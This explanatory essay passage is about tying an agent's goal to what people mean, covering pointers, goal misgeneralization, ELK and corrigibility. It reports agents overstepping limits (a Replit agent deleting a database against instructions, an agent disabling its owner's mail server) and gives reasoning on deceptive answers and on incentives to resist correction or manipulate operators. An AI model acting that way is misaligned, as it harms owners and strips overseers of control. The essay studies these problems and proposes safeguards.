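1. **Save an identifier that never changes.** When the worker picks the invoice, the program saves its database number, say 48213, from a system that doesn't reuse numbers. Code keeps this record outside the model's context, so a summary can't alter it.
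2. **Save a description to compare.** The program also saves details that should stay the same, such as the supplier, the date and the amount of 1,240 euros. The worker confirms them on the screen.
3. **Look again immediately before acting.** The program fetches invoice 48213 afresh and compares it with the saved description.
4. **Refuse if they don't match.** The program leaves the invoice alone and shows the worker the saved and current details side by side.

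Many databases can do the last two steps as one operation. The program sends an instruction to cancel invoice 48213 only if the supplier, date and amount still match. If they don't, the database changes nothing and returns a count of zero changed rows. Nothing else can alter those details between the comparison and the cancellation.

Checking the target against a saved description can reveal mistakes that checking the identifier does not. On the *Vincennes*, an operator who called up track number 4474 late in the flight would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away when the one he wanted was about 20 miles away. For Grigorev's clean-up, the saved description would have been a list of the duplicates, and the program would have stopped if the items to be destroyed included the live database. At PocketOS, the program could have compared the environment the agent was working in with the one the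 storage volume served.

The designer has to choose carefully which details the program checks. If they include the invoice's status, the program will refuse whenever a colleague marks the invoice as read, and the worker will soon learn to click through the warnings. If they include only the supplier, another invoice from the same printers will pass. When a website gives the agent only an image, there may be no identifier to save, so the agent has to recognize its target by appearance again and can mistake a similar item for it.

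The procedure also doesn't stop an agent from disobeying instructions. In the Replit case, the identifier and description could both have matched, because the agent deleted the database it was working on. Lemkin needed a system that denied the agent permission to delete it.

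## Whether pointing can fix the goal of a more general agent

Code can store an invoice's number, but people may also want an agent to "keep this project on schedule" or "look after my sister's welfare", and no database has a number for a sister's welfare. A *general agent*, one that can take on many kinds of task and plan how to do them, would still need something to tie its goal to what the person had in mind. Theorists have written about this since at least 2011, mostly without camera tracking in mind, and some of the difficulties they describe resemble a tracker's.

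### Caring about things nobody sees directly

The drone operator wants her sister to be safe, and a convincing picture of a safe sister wouldn't satisfy her. But she can't observe safety itself. She infers it from what she sees, which makes it a *latent variable*, something that a model of the world includes but nobody measures directly. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that most of what people value is like this. It describes a person as choosing actions to maximize

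$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$$

where $X$ is everything in the person's model of the world, $u$ is how much they value it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what they think is likely. The person can only work with the average, but what they want is for $u(X)$ itself to be high. An AI that helps them has to find out what each part of $X$ corresponds to in the world, if it corresponds to anything. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

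In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures from possible futures and asks for a ranking. Suppose there are three futures:

| What happens | What the pictures show | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No mass killings | Ordinary streets | Good |
| Mass killings that reach the news | Mass graves on television | Bad |
| Mass killings that nobody reports | Ordinary streets | Good |

The rule "avoid mass killings in the news" fits all three ratings, while "avoid mass killings" doesn't fit the last one, so an AI that learns from these ratings may learn to keep killings out of the news. The person could rate the AI's proposed actions instead of the pictures, but would then have to predict the results of each action, which people often can't do.

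Some pointers have no referent. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that wish. Trees are easier to point to because examining one tells an observer something about others, so even an AI with very different concepts could discover the pattern that people call a tree. Anyone who studies the lane will likewise find that the sister is a separate, lasting thing. Her welfare is harder to identify, because two careful observers could agree on everything she did today and still disagree about how well she is doing.

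### Learning the label instead of the thing

Programmers who want an AI to cure cancer can show it healthy patients, but the AI receives a pattern of pixels, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) works through a similar case, in which people use examples to teach an AI to build bridges.

In the simplest version, a program learns to recognize camera images of bridge-building, and the AI acts to produce such images. The AI can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The trainers can add that trick as a negative example, but they can't think of every trick in advance. In a better version, the AI first builds a model of the physical world, and the program classifies the situation in that model instead of the image. Playing the video no longer works, because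 the model contains a screen and no bridge.

But people had to label the examples. Suppose they labeled 1,000 and got ten wrong. "Someone is building a bridge" matches 990 of the labels, while "this is one of the situations that people labeled as bridge-building" matches all 1,000. Even if nobody makes a mistake, both readings match every label. More negative examples can't rule out the second reading, because people would have to label the same example both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

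Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* uses a chain of causes to describe the same problem. A farm grows a strawberry, one person carries it to a pedestal, and another sees it and classifies it. Each link helps explain the label, so the agent could take any of them as its goal. Trackers don't have this problem. SAM 2 can start following another cyclist instead of the sister, but the operator's click can't become its target.

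Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labeling anything. The two readings give different answers about those bridges. This works only if the AI can describe its model of the world in terms that people understand, which is also a hard problem.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent may also discover that its model of the world was wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal, keeping a room at a certain temperature, is defined by how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the agent can then no longer tell from the goal what to do. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a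 model.

De Blanc's worked example is much smaller. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program translates each new cell into the old ones, choosing the translation that makes the two models predict each other as well as possible:

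| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The value of a new cell is then the average value of the old cells it matches. Only old cell 4 had any value, so only new cell 5 has any now, and the agent goes to the right end, as hoped.

The correct target is less obvious with a different goal. If the person had chosen old cell 3, the translation would give new cell 4 the full value and new cell 3 about half, so the agent would go to cell 4. This is correct if the person meant "one step from the right end", but not if they meant "third from the left". The translation uses only the structure of the two corridors, not the person's reason for choosing that cell.

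The two cyclists could cause a similar crisis. Suppose a drone's model at first treats every sighting of a dark jacket as the same person, and is later revised to include two people. A translation based only on structure could match both riders to the single person in the old model, so that the drone values them equally.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and the table shows the best of ten runs. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own inputs, since those don't change when its theory does. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for them. Demski's improved bridge-builder could instead relearn what counts as a bridge from the original examples whenever its model changes. Matthews and colleagues did much the same when they realigned each new template with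 the first one. Both approaches have a similar weakness, because the original examples can't settle a distinction they didn't include.

### The coin at the end of the level

These arguments were mostly theoretical until researchers produced a related failure in trained agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills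 but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward throughout training, so training never settled which goal the agent would learn. This differs from a referent switch because the agent didn't start by pursuing the coin and then change targets. A monitor looking for a change partway through a level would have found none. The problem is closer to the operator's ambiguous click on a jacket than to the swap under the trees.

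As with trackers, a simple score can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent mostly touched the coin because it was in its path, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

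Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions can be too few. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 mazes out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. If training stops once the score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can accept that mouse. Their alternative has a second program choose the mazes where the mouse has the highest *regret*:

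$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average score of behavior $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, so regret is the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible one. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. In experiments, this method made goal misgeneralization less common but didn't always prevent it. The method also requires trainers who can create the unusual mazes and give the right reward in them, which is easy when the goal is cheese but much harder when it is welfare.

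It is hard to guess which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The two studies used different objects and mazes, so both results can be right, but a designer couldn't have used either one to predict the other. Brown and Young did find a pattern within their own mazes, and built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history.

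Another option is to make the agent's rules readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that acts by following a tree of simple decisions. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the general goal, and tests with the goal and the lava in new places confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition it had lost its skill rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

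### How far the comparison with trackers goes

The drone and the CoinRun agent both act on a stored stand-in for the goal. The drone compares each frame with its target model, and the CoinRun agent acts on whatever training left in its network. The drone has an advantage because it keeps the operator's frame and can check new views against it, while a trained network usually has no such record of what its trainers meant. An agent that gets its goal as a written instruction is more like the drone, as long as the exact words stay in its context.

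A tracker can also go wrong by learning from its own boxes. This can't explain the agent's mistake with the coin, because the reward came from the game and the agent had finished learning before the test. The comparison does apply to agents that write their own summaries or continue from a record of earlier work, as in the goal-drift experiments where several models adopted another model's mistake.

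Lookalikes cause trouble for both video trackers and more general agents. For an agent trained to collect a coin, the end of the level is a lookalike because it resembles the coin in reward, though not in appearance. Videnović and colleagues built DiDi because easy videos hid the differences between trackers, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program searches for difficult mazes for much the same reason. In both cases, the informative tests are those where following the lookalike leads to a different result from following the target.

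Competent behavior doesn't reveal the mistake either, because an agent with the wrong goal can look just as purposeful as one with the right goal. Brown and Young placed their agents in mazes with pairs of objects they hadn't trained on together. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which object was more popular in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

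People can ask a general agent what its goal is, but its answer may not settle the question. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't measure. One possible agent reports what it believes. Another gives the answer it expects the developers to judge correct. As long as the developers' judgments are right, both agents give the same answers, so feedback can't tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The proof doesn't show how often training produces the second kind of agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. If the operator asks "Are you still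 looking after my sister?", a "yes" is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may only be saying what it expects the operator to judge correct.

In other ways, a general agent has advantages over a tracker. If the sister takes off her jacket in the café, a tracker has only its pictures to identify her by. A general agent could remember that the day was warm, notice that a rider of the same height came out with the same bicycle, and conclude that she is probably the same person.

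The agent could also ask the office worker. Suppose the worker would lose 100 minutes if the agent cancelled the wrong invoice, and two minutes answering a question. If the agent weighs these losses as the drone did with a doubtful match, it should ask whenever it is less than 98% sure. An agent that is 90% sure will ask, but one that is 99% sure of the wrong invoice will go ahead, because it expects to lose only one minute by doing so. Asking works well when an agent can recognize its own doubt, but it doesn't catch a confident switch to the wrong target, and neither does a tracker's alarm.

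A general agent may also have to pursue things with no visible boundary. All the tracking scores depend on someone drawing a box around the target, and anyone can do that for the sister after a flight. Over a year, "this project" might get a new name and new staff, and half its work might move to another department. Two managers who know all this could still disagree about which half is the project. VOST's videos of torn paper raise the same difficulty, but an annotator can decide once what counts and apply that decision to every tracker. Testing an agent that pursues a project or a person's welfare requires someone to keep deciding what counts, and the agent's work may influence those decisions.

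### Knowing what someone meant

The most common objection is that capable models will understand what people want. Current language models usually understand ordinary requests without needing a word like "invoice" defined. They may also be able to infer much of what people want from limited evidence. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that people care about far more than their actions can show, and argues that human values have a generative structure, which could help an AI predict the values that actions don't reveal.

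This seems a good way to find a concept in the AI's model that matches the person's, which is part of Wentworth's problem. But an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it. Suppose training rewards an agent whenever the sister taps "I'm fine" on her phone. The agent may know that the operator cares about her welfare and still work to get taps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

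In practice, agents' understanding also still has gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had agreed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. To protect the secret, it disabled its own mail server, apparently without realizing that its owner would be unable to use it too. It could have asked the other person to change their password.

For everyday tasks, the objection is probably mostly right. Models that follow instructions have trained on a huge variety of requests, which should help just as a few randomly placed coins did. The objection is weaker for tasks unlike anything in training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues, for example, that a language model has no examples of a system far more capable than people behaving well, so it would have to extrapolate, and the result might not be what people would want.

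### When the target ought to change

Another objection is that a fixed referent is sometimes the wrong aim. The race director wants the drone to change riders when someone overtakes, and people change their minds about larger things too. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski imagines people who explain their honesty and their care for their families as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep these values anyway, abandon them all, or keep only some. An AI might predict their first reaction, but they might not trust that reaction themselves. Demski thinks they would need help to work out how to change, so an AI shouldn't treat the predicted reaction as their answer.

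In Demski's other example, people want to get rid of depression and think of it as one thing, while an AI's more detailed model contains only a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is gone, and it would help them less by going back to their simpler model. Demski proposes that the AI use a model that, by the people's own standards, tracks what they care about. A patient can reasonably trust a good psychiatrist's judgment of their depression more than their own.

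This gives a way to tell a wanted change from a switch. The director's drone changes riders under a rule the director chose, while the operator's drone changed because two jackets looked alike. When no rule covers a case, such as a project that splits in two, the agent should stop and ask. But the person's trust can't be the only test, since the operator also trusted the steady box on her screen. The psychiatrist has earned trust partly because patients got better, and an agent would need a similar record of results that people can check.

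### Resisting drift without resisting correction

An operator might tap the wrong rider at the start and notice a few minutes later. A drone that holds firmly to her first choice will keep following the wrong rider. With today's drones, she can fix this by drawing a new rectangle. A more capable agent that plans ahead could have a reason to prevent the correction. If its score is the number of minutes it spends with the first rider and ten minutes remain, it gets ten more points by ignoring her correction and none by accepting it.

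*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this incentive applies to whatever goal the agent actually acquired, even an ordinary one. The CoinRun agent is far too simple to resist anyone, but a capable agent with a similarly mistaken goal would have a reason to protect it. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Stuart Armstrong explains that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which affect how willing it is to learn new ones.

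Researchers call openness to correction *corrigibility*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) includes the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural", because an agent pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard* traces this view to the expectation that very capable AI will choose its actions purely by their outcomes. One reader objected that this account leaves out important subtleties in Yudkowsky's position. An agent that cares about following its latest valid instruction as well as about outcomes has less reason to resist.

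Drift and correction both change the target, so a rule against any change would block both. Drift comes from the agent's own observations and summaries, while a correction comes from the person with the authority to set the goal. A design that resists only drift therefore has to control what the agent and the person can each change.

A designer could give the drone two records: one that identifies the person to follow, which only the operator can change, and one that describes that person's appearance, which the tracker can update when the person takes off a jacket. The drone's goal is to follow whoever the first record currently identifies. When the operator chooses someone else, the program also clears the second record so that the drone doesn't return to the first rider because of old pictures. The program should check that the command came from the operator, since a thief could otherwise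 use the correction channel to redirect the drone.

This removes the reason to ignore the operator, but it can give the drone a reason to influence her. Suppose the drone expects to follow the first rider for only six more minutes before losing her in some woods, but expects to follow the second rider, who is staying on the open lane, for ten. It would gain four points if the operator switched to the second rider, and it could encourage this by showing her an unflattering picture of the first. Demski calls the general version the hard problem of *wireheading*, in which an AI that has to satisfy people's wishes may change those wishes to make them easier to satisfy.

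A designer could cancel the gain by adjusting the score whenever the operator changes the target:

$$S = M_B + (E_A - E_B)$$

$M_B$ is the number of minutes the drone spends with the new rider after the change. $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the minutes it expected with the old and new riders when the change came. In the example, the adjustment is 6 − 10 = −4, so the drone expects six points whether or not the operator changes the target. It still gets more points by following the new rider well. But it now has no reason to keep the correction channel working, and might let its radio fail to save power. The designer has to require a working channel separately, for example by making the drone hover whenever it loses contact. The adjustment also depends on honest and accurate estimates. Armstrong says the problem of agents manipulating how they acquire values is fully solved when they work with probabilities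 over possible goals, but that this may be too restrictive for general agents.

All of this assumes that the goal is stored in a record that someone can edit. That is true of a drone, and of a software agent whose target is in a database that the model can't change. An agent that learned its goal in training has no such record. In their experiments, Brown and Young gave agents new targets by retraining them, and agents that had learned to reach one object and then another still tended to value features of the first.
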